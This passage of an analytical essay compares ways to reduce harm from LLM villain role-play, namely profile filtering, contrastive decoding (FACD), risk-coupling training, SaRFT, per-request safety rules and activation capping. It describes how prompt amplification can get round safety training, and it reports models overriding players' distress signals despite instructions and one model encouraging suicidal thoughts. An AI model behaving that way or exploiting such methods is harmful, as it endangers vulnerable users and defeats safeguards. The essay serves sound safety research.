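Removing a villain's values is likely to weaken the plan behind his threats more than the individual threats. Suppose Moriarty threatens Watson on Monday so that Holmes will leave London before a robbery on Friday. A model with the filtered profile can still write the threat if the scene is tense enough. But it is less likely to connect the threat with the robbery, because the profile no longer includes his criminal organisation or his wish to stay invisible. Moriarty could end up making a series of unpleasant remarks with no plan behind them, a fault Yi and colleagues also found in villains with full profiles.

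The story as a whole may hold up better than the villain's portrayal. Olmo's scenes improved while its villains became less faithful, so a filtered Moriarty might appear in a readable scene. Fans of Conan Doyle would probably notice what was missing, though someone who has never read him may not.

Replacing the deleted goals with harmless ones also seems to weaken the portrayal. Qwen3-235B scored 33.13 on CoSER when playing immoral characters that Jun and colleagues had rewritten as moral, compared with 38.06 for characters who were moral from the start. DeepSeek's rewritten characters also scored below its original moral ones, whichever baseline is correct. The comparison is rough because the characters and scenes differ, but it suggests that a profile reversed by a model may be harder to play than one that was always consistent.

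A broad filter would also affect many characters who are not villains. The full Moral RolePlay dataset has about 15,000 portrayals of egoists and 1,400 of villains. If the filter treats selfish goals as immoral, most of the characters it weakens will be egoists such as misers, social climbers and unfaithful husbands, who pose little danger to anyone outside the story. Fidelity also drops most sharply for this group.

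### Where a weaker villain is acceptable

Losing a villain's values matters least in companion products, where a user talks to one character for weeks or months. A manipulator in a novel manipulates other characters, but in a companion app the only other person is the user, and there may be no plot that depends on the manipulation. Removing the character's aim of making people dependent on him therefore takes little from the portrayal and may protect the user.

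Some adults want a companion who seems dangerous, and they could fairly object that a filter removes that choice. But much of such a character's appeal comes from his temperament, and he can remain sarcastic, arrogant and secretive without the goal of controlling the user.

Protecting young users is another good reason to accept a weaker portrayal, and some providers already apply stricter rules to them. Children's fiction has always had antagonists with limited aims, such as the Grinch, whose wish to stop Christmas from coming is enough to drive the plot. This suggests giving a villain a milder goal rather than deleting the goal. A milder goal works less well for a seventeen-year-old studying *Macbeth*, since Lady Macbeth makes little sense without her ambition and her willingness to kill for it. A school could use the full profile under supervision.

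One could also argue that filtering does little harm to the portrayal at present if models mostly replace scheming with shouting. PersonaGym gives this some support, because immoral characters score between 2.99 and 3.77 on Toxicity Control while moral ones score at least 4.87. But the argument will weaken as models improve, because a filter could do a great deal of harm to a good portrayal. GLM-4.6's villains already score higher than the average model's egoists.

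There is some evidence that staying in character can itself be harmful. When Ghate and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 as the game antagonist, the models overrode the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, respectively. A player who signals distress is worse off if the villain responds with more menace than if it breaks character.

A filter is probably not the right remedy, though. The system prompt explicitly told the models to respect these signals, and they did not. A villain without a goal may have less reason to press on, but removing the goal does not help the model recognize when to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem with the same instructions, so the right fix may also depend on the model.

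### Uses that need a convincing villain

The obvious argument against filtering is that it weakens fiction for adults. The villain's goal gives the hero something to prevent, and readers judge the hero partly by the quality of the opposition. A writer who uses a model as an assistant can work around a filter by putting the motive into the scene or writing the villain's lines herself, but a player in an interactive game can't, because she depends on the villain to surprise her.

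Softening a villain may also be morally harmful, because a story can condemn cruelty only if it shows some. Conan Doyle's Moriarty is brilliant and courteous, but the reader also learns that he has people killed. A filter that removes his contempt for other lives but keeps his brilliance and courtesy could make him more appealing than he is in the original. Whether readers would admire him more would have to be tested, since fidelity scores don't measure admiration.

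Teaching depends on how realistic the portrayal is. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, hosts a summary of Yi and colleagues' paper that lists education among the uses that suffer when models can't play the full range of human psychology. For example, a bank might want its customers to practise recognising a fraudster on the telephone. A real fraudster is patient, friendly and plausible. If the model plays him as rude and impatient, customers learn to look for the wrong signs. If a filter removes his goal of stealing their savings, they have no fraud to detect.

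A defender of filtering could reply that such exercises need a narrow script that a trainer can write and check, not a general-purpose villain. This is reasonable for planned lessons, but it requires the developer to switch the filter off for those lessons.

Social scientists also use language models to stand in for people in simulated societies. Some people in any society are selfish, and a simulation without them will produce misleading results about fraud, free-riding or the effect of punishment. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of varied behaviour among the known weaknesses of these simulations.

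In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports 2,700 simulated games between models instructed to be greedy, fair or selfless. Fair players came closest to human norms for their type, while greedy and selfless players fell short of theirs. The proposed explanation is that training has made the models cooperative. Since the selfless players also fell short, the models seem to tend towards moderation and fairness, not just kindness.

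The choice of model also affects the portrayal. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models, such as o3-mini, acted in their own interest by default but more altruistically when they saw social norms on a shared message board. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently pursued the common good even when this left them worse off. Filtering selfish goals out of the profiles would add a second bias to the model's own, which is already hard to see.

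Aggregate results may not reveal the problem. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares models with people in repeated cooperation games on networks and finds that the models resemble people as a group but not as individuals. A simulation could therefore produce a realistic overall level of cooperation from unrealistic individuals, which would matter to a researcher using it to predict what happens when a few people start cheating.

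In a simulation, the models talk only to one another, so most of the reasons for filtering don't apply and the researcher can leave the profiles intact. This avoids making the portrayal less faithful through filtering, but it doesn't restore the selfishness and deceit that alignment training has already weakened.

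## Using the filtered description as a contrast during generation

Jun and colleagues never have a model play a villain from the filtered profile alone. Their method, Field-Aware Contrastive Decoding (FACD), keeps the full profile and uses the filtered one for comparison. At each step the model computes its next-token scores twice, once with each profile in the prompt. The rest of the input, including the text generated so far, is identical. FACD then combines the two sets of scores:

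z = z_full + a(z_full − z_filtered)

The difference in brackets is what the deleted fields contribute to each token's score. The score from the full profile already includes this contribution once, and the weight a sets how much more of it to add. Jun and colleagues set a to 1, so the deleted fields count double. If the filter deletes nothing, the difference is zero and the character speaks as before.

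Suppose Moriarty's line so far is "If Holmes follows me, I will", and the only possible continuations are "crush" and "help". In this example, with invented numbers, "crush" scores 2.0 and "help" scores 1.5 under the full profile, and they score 0.5 and 2.5 under the filtered profile. At a = 1, the combined score is 2.0 + (2.0 − 0.5) = 3.5 for "crush" and 1.5 + (1.5 − 2.5) = 0.5 for "help". This raises the probability of "crush" from 0.62 under the full profile alone to 0.95.

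### From two models to two profiles

In its original form, contrastive decoding used two models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" model in the same family. Small models repeat themselves and wander off the subject more often than large ones, so the subtraction penalises text with those faults. In one example, the expert gave a higher probability to repeating the word "Hawaii" than to the year "1961", which it gave only 0.1, but the subtraction led to "1961" being selected. Human raters comparing texts for coherence preferred this method to ordinary sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

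Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, needed only one model. They adapted a technique from image generation and compared the model's scores with and without the prompt. Their guidance strength equals 1 + a in the formula above, so the prompt has no effect at a strength of 0, and generation is ordinary at 1. They also replaced the no-prompt side of the comparison with a "negative prompt" that describes what the output should avoid.

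Dong and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to system prompts, and FACD takes its formula from them. Their main version compares a persona with the default assistant prompt. Qwen-2.5-14B had played the struggling mathematics student badly, scoring 91%. With the contrast, the score fell to 31.5% at a = 1 and to 11% at a = 2. But at a = 2 the score of the model's strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a weight between 0.5 and 1, and raising it only if the model still fails to follow the prompt.

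They also found that the choice of negative prompt matters. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to answer questions on one subject and refuse all others. Without contrast, it accepted 99% of the relevant questions but refused only 18% of the irrelevant ones. The table gives the results at a = 2.

| Negative prompt | Relevant questions accepted | Irrelevant questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 44% | 81% |
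| An assistant that answers everything, whatever its role | 97% | 55% |

The default prompt differs from the role in many ways, and the contrast amplified all of them, making the model too reluctant to answer anything. The specific negative prompt isolated the unwanted behaviour much better. FACD applies the same principle. Its filtered profile keeps Moriarty's name, composure and most of his history, so the contrast with the full profile should mainly amplify his criminal aims and values.

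FACD's formula omits one safeguard from the original method. Li and colleagues noticed that subtraction can give meaningless tokens the highest scores. In the "Hawaii" example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the expert, but its probability under the amateur was tens of thousands of times lower, so it had the largest difference. They therefore excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the expert's most probable token. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar threshold to the version that compares prompts.

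FACD has some protection against nonsense tokens even without a threshold, because its formula also includes the full profile's own score. With log-probabilities as scores, "NetMessage" would score about −19.6 + 10.5a, while a sensible token with a probability of 0.1 under both prompts would stay at −2.3. "NetMessage" would overtake it only when a exceeded about 1.6. One model's predictions under two profiles should rarely differ as much as the predictions of two models of very different sizes, so nonsense is probably not a serious risk at a = 1, but larger weights still call for caution.

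### What a negative weight would do

The same formula also describes filtering for harm reduction. If a = −1, then

z = z_full − (z_full − z_filtered) = z_filtered

At a weight of −1, the full profile's scores cancel out, and the model generates exactly what it would from the filtered profile alone. Weights between −1 and 0 give a weighted average of the two sets of scores, which acts as a partial filter. This reading of negative weights is a deduction from the formula, and Jun and colleagues did not test it. The table continues the example.

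| Weight a | Score of "crush" | Score of "help" | Probability of "crush" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Villainy amplified (FACD) |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 | Full profile |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.32 | Partial filter |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.12 | Filtered profile |

A partial filter could be useful where complete deletion would weaken the role-play too much. An interactive crime game might use a weight of −0.3 for adults and −1 for teenagers, with the same two profiles. The developer could also change the weight during a story, for instance when a user seems distressed.

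*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the scale works as the formula implies. The paper uses the same arithmetic to control how far a chat model adapts its answers to a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler". There too, a weight of −1 removes the fact and 0 is ordinary prompting. Fifteen people rated how personalised the model's film descriptions were for a user who liked a particular genre, using descriptions written with weights from −1 to 3. The ratings rose with the weight (rank correlation 0.67). But a preference for comedies is much simpler to weaken than a villain's character. The published examples also use whole-number weights, so they do not show what happens between −1 and 0.

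Weights below −1 go further than deletion. They are equivalent to amplifying the filtered profile and using the full one as the negative prompt. At a = −2, the probability of "crush" falls to 0.01. He and colleagues' results suggest, however, that writing a kind profile would work better than a negative weight for making Moriarty kind. In their experiments, a negative weight on a statement that the user was bad at science had less effect than a positive weight on the opposite statement. They suspect that the reverse of a description has no clear meaning for the model. At a weight of −3, one answer called Newton's second law "the law of torque" and explained it in terms of rotation.

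The effect of a partial filter may also be less gradual than the probabilities suggest. Jun and colleagues ran most of their role-playing models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At that setting, Moriarty would say "crush" at any weight above −0.2 and "help" below it. Other words would switch at other weights, so a whole scene could still change gradually, but a developer could not assume that the character's menace would fall in proportion to the weight.

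The effect of the weight may fade as a scene goes on, because both runs take the scene so far as input. Once Moriarty has threatened Watson, the run with the filtered profile also has that threat in its input and may well continue with similar threats. The two sets of scores then become more alike, leaving less difference to amplify or remove.

### More faithful villains

Jun and colleagues tested FACD on two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, in the same CoSER scenes as before. The table gives the scores with the full profile alone and with FACD.

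| | Qwen3-8B, full profile | Qwen3-8B, FACD | Mistral-Small, full profile | Mistral-Small, FACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral scenes: character fidelity | 6.39 | 14.38 | 15.78 | 24.38 |
| Immoral scenes: anthropomorphism | 8.55 | 11.39 | 17.85 | 18.37 |
| Immoral scenes: storyline quality | 41.71 | 41.95 | 53.82 | 53.52 |
| Immoral scenes: average | 18.88 | 22.57 | 29.15 | 32.09 |
| Moral scenes: character fidelity | 11.39 | 13.91 | 27.12 | 26.22 |
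| Moral scenes: average | 24.88 | 27.07 | 35.04 | 34.31 |

FACD more than doubled fidelity in immoral scenes for Qwen3-8B and raised it by more than half for Mistral-Small. The gap between moral and immoral scenes on this rubric disappeared for Qwen3-8B and shrank from 11.34 to 1.84 points for Mistral-Small. FACD also raised the average score in the hardest scenes, where all three characters are immoral, from about 16 to 20 for Qwen3-8B and from about 25 to 29 for Mistral-Small.

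The scores more than doubled, but they started so low that the improvement is smaller than it sounds. Under CoSER's standard formula, a gain of eight points means the judge's total for an 18-turn scene fell by about 1.6 severity points, from about 24, so the villains still often departed from their profiles.

Storyline quality hardly changed, which supports Jun and colleagues' claim that FACD restores traits from the profile instead of just making the scenes more intense. It is less clear which traits it restores. Models tend to replace a villain's scheming with open aggression, and a method that works one token at a time may more easily promote a word like "crush" than make a character keep a secret for ten turns. An overall fidelity score cannot show whether FACD restores the scheming or only the aggression.

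Moral scenes changed too, although FACD has no effect on a profile that passes the filter intact, so the filter must have deleted fields from some of the profiles in these scenes. A scene labelled moral may include one immoral character, which could explain part of the change. MoralBERT may also have flagged the values of some good characters, in which case FACD would have amplified those values.

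Human raters also preferred FACD, but by very different amounts for the two models. They gave each performance one score from 1 to 5 that covered both fidelity and dialogue quality.

| | Full profile | FACD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, immoral | 2.69 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, moral | 3.19 | 3.56 |
| Mistral-Small, immoral | 3.39 | 3.47 |
| Mistral-Small, moral | 3.63 | 3.68 |

The gain of 0.56 for Qwen's villains is substantial, but the gain of 0.08 for Mistral's could easily be chance in a sample of about 20 immoral characters. Yet Mistral had the larger gain in fidelity in the judge model's scores. The paper is also inconsistent about which Qwen model was tested, naming Qwen3-8B in its results and the much larger Qwen3-235B in its description of the procedure.

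These results matter for harm reduction mainly because the difference between the two profiles' scores evidently carries information about the villain. Adding this difference makes the portrayal more villainous in the way the profile describes, so subtracting it should make the portrayal less villainous. Subtracting it could have a much smaller effect, though, because models express a villain's values weakly to begin with.

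### Which deleted fields matter

Jun and colleagues also varied what they left out of the comparison profile. The model always generated from the full profile, so the contrast amplified whatever was missing from the comparison profile. They do not name the model used in this experiment, but the FACD scores match those of Qwen3-8B, whose scores without contrast are in the first row.

| Missing from the comparison profile | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes |
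|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no contrast) | 24.88 | 18.88 |
| Everything except Personal Attributes | 22.02 | 18.40 |
| Personality Traits | 23.27 | 18.81 |
| Interpersonal Relationships | 23.18 | 20.53 |
| Motivations | 25.64 | 20.42 |
| Abilities | 24.61 | 19.60 |
| All disposition-sensitive fields, moral or immoral | 24.75 | 21.11 |
| Fields that MoralBERT classifies as immoral (FACD) | 27.07 | 22.57 |

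Amplifying nearly the whole profile made both kinds of scene slightly worse than using no contrast. Jun and colleagues suggest that the comparison profile is then too sparse to provide a useful contrast. Amplifying only the personality traits did not help either, perhaps because models already portray those reasonably well.

Amplifying the three Motivations fields (goal, morality and worldview) raised the score in immoral scenes by 1.54 points, compared with 3.69 for FACD. Relationships alone contributed slightly more than Motivations. Much of what makes a villain recognisable therefore seems to lie outside the Motivations fields, and a filter that deletes only those fields would probably leave much of it intact. This evidence is indirect, since the scores measure the quality of the performance and the contributions of different fields may not be additive.

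The last two rows support using a classifier. Deleting a fixed list of sensitive fields from every comparison profile worked fairly well, but choosing fields by their content gave better scores in both kinds of scene. MoralBERT makes many mistakes, but its choices were still useful here. This does not show that they are good enough for safety, because a missed field only weakens the contrast in FACD, while in a filtered profile it is passed directly to the model.

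### More flagged utterances

Jun and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on each utterance to check whether playing villains more faithfully also produces more unsafe text. The table shows the share of immoral characters' utterances that Llama Guard 4 flagged.

| Model | Full profile | FACD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.304% | 0.687% | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.221% | 0.495% | 2.2 |

They call the increase marginal, which is fair in absolute terms, since it amounts to three or four more flagged lines per thousand. But the rate more than doubled in both models, and a service that generates millions of villains' lines a day would produce thousands more flagged lines.

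These percentages probably reflect very few flagged lines. The dataset has 34 existing works and 34 generated stories, each with three scenes of 18 turns, or about 3,700 lines. If immoral characters spoke half of them, the classifier flagged about 6 lines before and 13 after for Qwen3-8B, and about 4 and 9 for Mistral-Small. Neither increase would be statistically significant alone, and the two together would be borderline. The similar ratios are suggestive, but a few lines could change them.

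Extending the trend in the other direction gives a guess at what filtering would achieve. If each step of 1 in the weight multiplies the rate by the same factor, a = −1 would reduce the rate to about 0.13% for Qwen3-8B and 0.10% for Mistral-Small, not far above the rates for moral characters. However, no evidence supports the assumption that the factor is constant.

The lack of a human user in these scenes matters more for FACD than for ordinary role-play. Villains become more dangerous when a request fits their aims, and FACD strengthens those aims. Jun and colleagues also did not measure harm over long conversations, and a model that plays a manipulator better might have more influence on a lonely user after several weeks.

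### Cost, access and misuse

FACD runs the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. The original contrastive decoding added much less computation because its second model was about a hundred times smaller than the first. Citing the extra computation, Jun and colleagues tested FACD on only some of their models and left out the two largest, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v3.2. DeepSeek-v3.2 already played villains the most faithfully of the five models, so it is uncertain how much FACD would help a stronger model.

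The method also requires access to the model's scores for its whole vocabulary. Companies can use it on models they run themselves, and anyone can use it on a downloaded open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually cannot. This limits honest developers more than people determined to misuse the method, who can choose an open model. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying a system prompt could help people get around a model's safety training. They add that the method only strengthens instructions already in the prompt, but this offers little reassurance when the prompt describes a murderer.

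Complete filtering has neither of these drawbacks. At a = −1 the full profile's scores cancel out, so the developer can skip that run and give the model only the filtered profile, even if the model is closed. Only a partial filter needs both runs. Before using one, a developer should check whether a single run with a milder goal in the profile, such as ruining Holmes's reputation instead of killing him, gives much the same result.

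## Reducing harm without editing the description

A filter shortens the character's profile before the user types anything, so the model reads the same profile whatever the user asks. The filtered profile of Moriarty, for example, describes a composed mathematician and strategist with no stated aims. One user asks him to explain the binomial theorem, another wants a tense scene with Holmes on a train, and a third asks how he would get poison past a guard. The filter removes motives that the second user's scene needs, and it treats the third request, the only dangerous one, no differently from the others.

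Other methods leave the description unchanged and intervene during training, when the request arrives, while the model generates its reply, or after the reply is written. All of them can take into account, to some extent, what the user says.

### When a request fits the villain

Tang and colleagues use the term "risk coupling" for the rise in danger when a request fits a particular villain's story, as when a user asks the Joker about the resources for his plan. They say a villain's prejudices and aggression come out mainly in response to such requests. There is little danger in asking a baker the same question or asking the Joker about the weather.

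To measure coupling, they have GPT-4 write a library of typical risky interactions for each villain. A small model then converts texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average similarity between the user's request and the entries in the library:

G(r, x) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(E(r + x), E(r + aᵢ))

Here r is the character's description, x the request, aᵢ an entry in the library, n the number of entries and E the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For Moriarty, the question about poison should score well above the one about the binomial theorem.

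The score may be high for questions that are dramatic but not dangerous. One of the instructions for building the library is for GPT-4 to write confrontational lines that other characters would direct at the villain, with Clarice Starling's conversations with Hannibal Lecter as a model. If Holmes asked Moriarty whether he felt any remorse, the question would probably score high, even though a good answer need not harm anyone.

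The evidence for risk coupling is also somewhat indirect. Tang and colleagues compared the internal states of one of their trained models on 500 samples. In an early layer, requests that led to safe and unsafe content were mixed together, but in the late layers they formed separate clusters. They conclude that coupling doesn't show in the style or syntax of a request, so a list of forbidden words would probably miss much of it. A more direct test would give the same villain matching and unrelated requests and count the unsafe replies to each kind.

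### Villains in the training data

The same group's training experiment concerns harm that no profile filter can prevent, because a filter doesn't change the trained model. They kept the training set at about 25,500 dialogues and replaced ordinary characters' dialogues with villains' in steps of 10%, from none to 12,729. The average lengths of requests and replies hardly changed, so length can't explain the results.

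More dialogue from villains improved role-play but lowered the safety scores modestly. The plotted scores span about 0.04 on offensiveness and 0.06 on bias, on scales from 0 to 1.

Tang and colleagues chose the 21 villains for their potential to produce biased or harmful content, so the result may reflect nasty dialogue more than villainy. Their list includes Rorschach, the vigilante in *Watchmen*, whom many readers would call an antihero.

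A developer could leave villains out of the training data. This is roughly like filtering a profile, but at the training stage, and it has a similar drawback because the model then plays villains less well.

The group also surveyed nine models, from GPT-3.5 to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. All of these predate 2025, so the survey is now mostly of historical interest. Its main chart is also weak evidence of a trade-off. It converts each model's safety score S and role-play score U into shares:

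safety share = eˢ / (eˢ + eᵁ)

The two shares always add up to one, so a larger safety share means a smaller role-play share even if the abilities don't conflict. The training experiment is much better evidence of whether they do.

### Predicting how cautious a reply should be

The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose is to train the model to estimate, before each reply, how safe and how true to character the reply should be. They call it Adaptive Dynamic Multi-Preference. It works as follows:

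1. Two reward models, which are small models that score text, rate every reply in the training data. One rates safety (Rₛ) and the other rates role-play (Rᵤ).
2. The researchers write both ratings into the training text, in front of the reply.
3. The model learns to produce the ratings and then the reply, given the character and the request.
4. In use, it generates its own ratings for a new request and continues with a reply to match.

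The training loss has a part for each task:

L = −log p(Rᵤ, Rₛ | r, x) − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | r, x, Rᵤ, Rₛ, earlier tokens)

The first part rewards correct ratings, and the second rewards a reply y that fits them. In a check on 500 samples, replies with higher predicted ratings tended to get higher actual ratings, and this trend was clearer for safety than for role-play.

High-risk requests are rare in ordinary role-play data, so the group added a stage called Coupling Margin Sampling. It starts from 4,886 samples closely related to the 21 villains' stories and uses the coupling score G to decide how much weight safety should get. The weight is random, with mean

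μ = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × sigmoid(k(G − 0.5))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k controls how steeply. The safety target is always the maximum, but the role-play target falls as the safety weight rises. For example, if k = 5 and the safety weight is limited to between 0.5 and 1, a request with G = 0.1 gets an average safety weight of 0.56, which puts the role-play target 88% of the way up its range. At G = 0.9, the average weight is 0.94 and the role-play target is only 12% of the way up.

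The model writes 20 replies to each sample with these targets. The researchers then train it on the replies that the safety reward model rates above a threshold. G is needed only at this stage, so when a user later talks to the villain, the model has to detect the risk without G.

The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same role-play data. The role-play score averages five measures of knowledge, style and social behaviour, and the safety score averages results on the offensiveness and bias questions from SafetyBench. Higher is better for both.

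| Model and training | Role-play | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive preferences | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, with high-risk samples | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, adaptive preferences | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, with high-risk samples | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Adaptive preferences improved both scores in both models. The high-risk samples made both models safer still, but Mistral-Nemo got worse in other ways, most of all on neutral social behaviour, where its score fell from 0.69 to 0.56. Training meant for villains therefore seems to have affected ordinary characters too. Leaving the coupling score out of the sampling for Llama reduced safety, which suggests that matching caution to the request accounts for part of the safety gain.

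These safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what the villains say in conversation. A small human evaluation gives limited evidence of that. Three graduate students held four-turn conversations with five villains and compared the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They rated the new method about the same as the others on role-play and better on safety.

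In the published conversations, some of the safety comes from leaving out usable detail. Hannibal Lecter stays in character when he answers a question about his crimes with a metaphor about preparing a dish, whereas the ordinary models describe practical steps. But the Joker says in one conversation that he won't hurt children, and in another that he never targets innocent lives for fun. Tang and colleagues count this as a success, though a reader might find that the model has edited his values mid-scene, much as a filter edits them beforehand.

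### Fine-tuning that protects refusals

Developers often fine-tune a model on one character's dialogue to improve its performance in the role. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects safety by training 95 versions of Llama-3-8B, one for each character in the RoleBench dataset. The original model refused 98.46% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, while the fine-tuned versions refused 74.78% on average.

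The loss depended heavily on the character. After fine-tuning, the version that played Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94%. These figures measure the danger of usable instructions more directly than most role-play measures do, because they are based on requests for help with something harmful.

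The group's remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), first finds the lines in a character's training data that do most to weaken safety. The researchers give the original model two different system prompts, one with the character's profile and one that adds unsafe instructions to it. For each training example they compute

s_role = log(p_role / p_original)

s_unsafe = log(p_unsafe / p_original)

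where each p is the probability of the example's reply under that prompt, or without a system prompt for p_original. An example counts as harmful if s_unsafe is larger. Since p_original appears in both scores, it cancels out, and the rule picks the replies that the unsafe instructions make more probable. No one has to label anything as immoral, and the selection adapts to the character. It marked about 41% of Gaston's examples as harmful and 20% of Hawking's.

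The model then trains on all the examples, harmful ones included, with an extra penalty:

L = L_role-play + λ L_KL

L_KL measures how far the model's output probabilities on the harmful examples have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can learn Gaston's boasting from the rest of the data while staying close to its original behaviour where his lines are most abrasive.

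The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests refused in three test sets, over ten characters.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.06 | 72.97 | 87.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31 | 81.31 | 91.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10 | 91.44 | 95.15 |

SaRFT recovered 56% to 82% of the lost refusals, and its role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning. It is less clear how much the careful selection of examples contributes. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama still refused 82.86% of requests, keeping about 70% of the improvement. Selection mattered much more for jailbreaks, requests written to get around a model's safety training. The refusal rate for these was 46.10% with ordinary fine-tuning, 46.42% with random examples and 62.48% with SaRFT.

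A higher refusal rate on jailbreaks may not mean that a model has become safer. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly raised the rate in Qwen and Gemma, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had become worse at understanding the ciphers and code that disguise some of these requests.

Another method, ROSE, acts while the fine-tuned model generates text and needs no further training. It brought Llama's refusal rate back to 94.48%, almost the original level, but kept only about 42% of the improvement in role-play.

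SaRFT needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the group trained a separate model for each character. It also repairs damage caused by fine-tuning. A developer who only puts a profile in the system prompt may have a milder version of this problem, or none at all. Zhao and colleagues show that a prompt with unsafe instructions lowers refusals on one test set from 91.4% to 63.3%, but they give no refusal rate for a profile alone, so it is unclear how much harm a filter could prevent. None of their models exceeded 9 billion parameters.

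### Rules and examples for each request

Customers of a closed model can't retrain it, but they can add text to its prompt. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, keep the full character profile and add guidance chosen for each request. The guidance comes from a store with three levels:

- general safety rules that apply to every character
- rules for how a particular character should refuse
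- examples of earlier replies that were both safe and in character

When a request arrives, a language model selects the relevant rules, and a search system finds examples that resemble the request. The prompt then contains the profile, the rules, the examples and the user's message, in that order.

The system builds its store of rules and examples from the character's failures. An automated tester writes requests meant to make the character fail, and a judge model checks each reply for safety and fidelity to the character. If a reply fails either check, one model writes or corrects a rule, and another rewrites the reply until it passes. The system then stores the successful rewrite as a new example. Requiring both safety and fidelity is sensible because it rules out flat refusals as well as dangerous replies that stay in character.

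In the published example, a user asks for the recipe of an undetectable poison. Without the added guidance, the model gives the same standard refusal as both Freddy Krueger and D'Artagnan, the hero of *The Three Musketeers*. With it, D'Artagnan calls poison a coward's weapon, and Freddy mocks the user for wanting something so dull and tells them to use claws instead. Neither gives a recipe, but the model also refused without the guidance, so the improvement here is in the acting. Freddy's reply is no practical help to a poisoner, but it would probably still count as aggressive under the labels that Tang and colleagues use.

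Liao and colleagues tested the method on two large commercial models. The role-play score mainly reflects word overlap with reference answers in RoleBench, and the other columns give refusal rates as percentages.

| Model | Role-play | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.61 | 96.13 | 62.50 |
| Kimi-K2 with guidance | 35.42 | 97.40 | 78.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.36 | 97.16 | 79.55 |
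| GPT-5.2 with guidance | 35.60 | 97.84 | 84.00 |

Both models already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so almost all of the safety gain is on jailbreaks. Part of the large measured gain in role-play may come from copying the benchmark's style, because the judge used RoleBench's reference answers while the system was building its store.

The parts of the store serve different purposes. Without the examples, Kimi-K2's role-play score fell to 26.51, close to where it started. Without the rules, the model refused 73.10% of jailbreaks. The automated tester mattered most for safety, since the model refused only 66.08% when the store was built without it.

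A store built for one model can also help another. Kimi-K2 refused 70.15% of jailbreaks when it used the store built for GPT-5.2, and this improvement was about half of what it got from its own store. Of the hardest requests that the tester produced after 1,000 rounds, the best-prepared version refused 76%, while the model without guidance refused 62%.

For Moriarty, this approach keeps the criminal empire in the profile and adds a way for him to decline, perhaps by remarking that he never discusses methods with amateurs. The approach requires building the store, searching it for every request and using a longer prompt. The tests mostly use single requests, so they provide little evidence about gradual influence over a long conversation.

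### Limiting drift from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses long conversations. To measure how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character at any moment, the researchers had three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to the average of the model's ordinary answers.

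A model's position along this axis changes during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions keep it near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, and questions that press the model to reflect on itself, tend to move it away from that end, and it may then behave in harmful or bizarre ways. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted steadily away and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

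Lu and colleagues prevent such drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the model's activation at some layer, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the minimum, the capped activation is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

The product h·v is the current position. If the minimum, τ, is 2 and the position is 3, nothing changes. If the position is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis and changes no other direction. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the minimum is the 25th percentile of the positions in a set of sample responses, and in Qwen3-32B the cap applies to layers 46 to 53.

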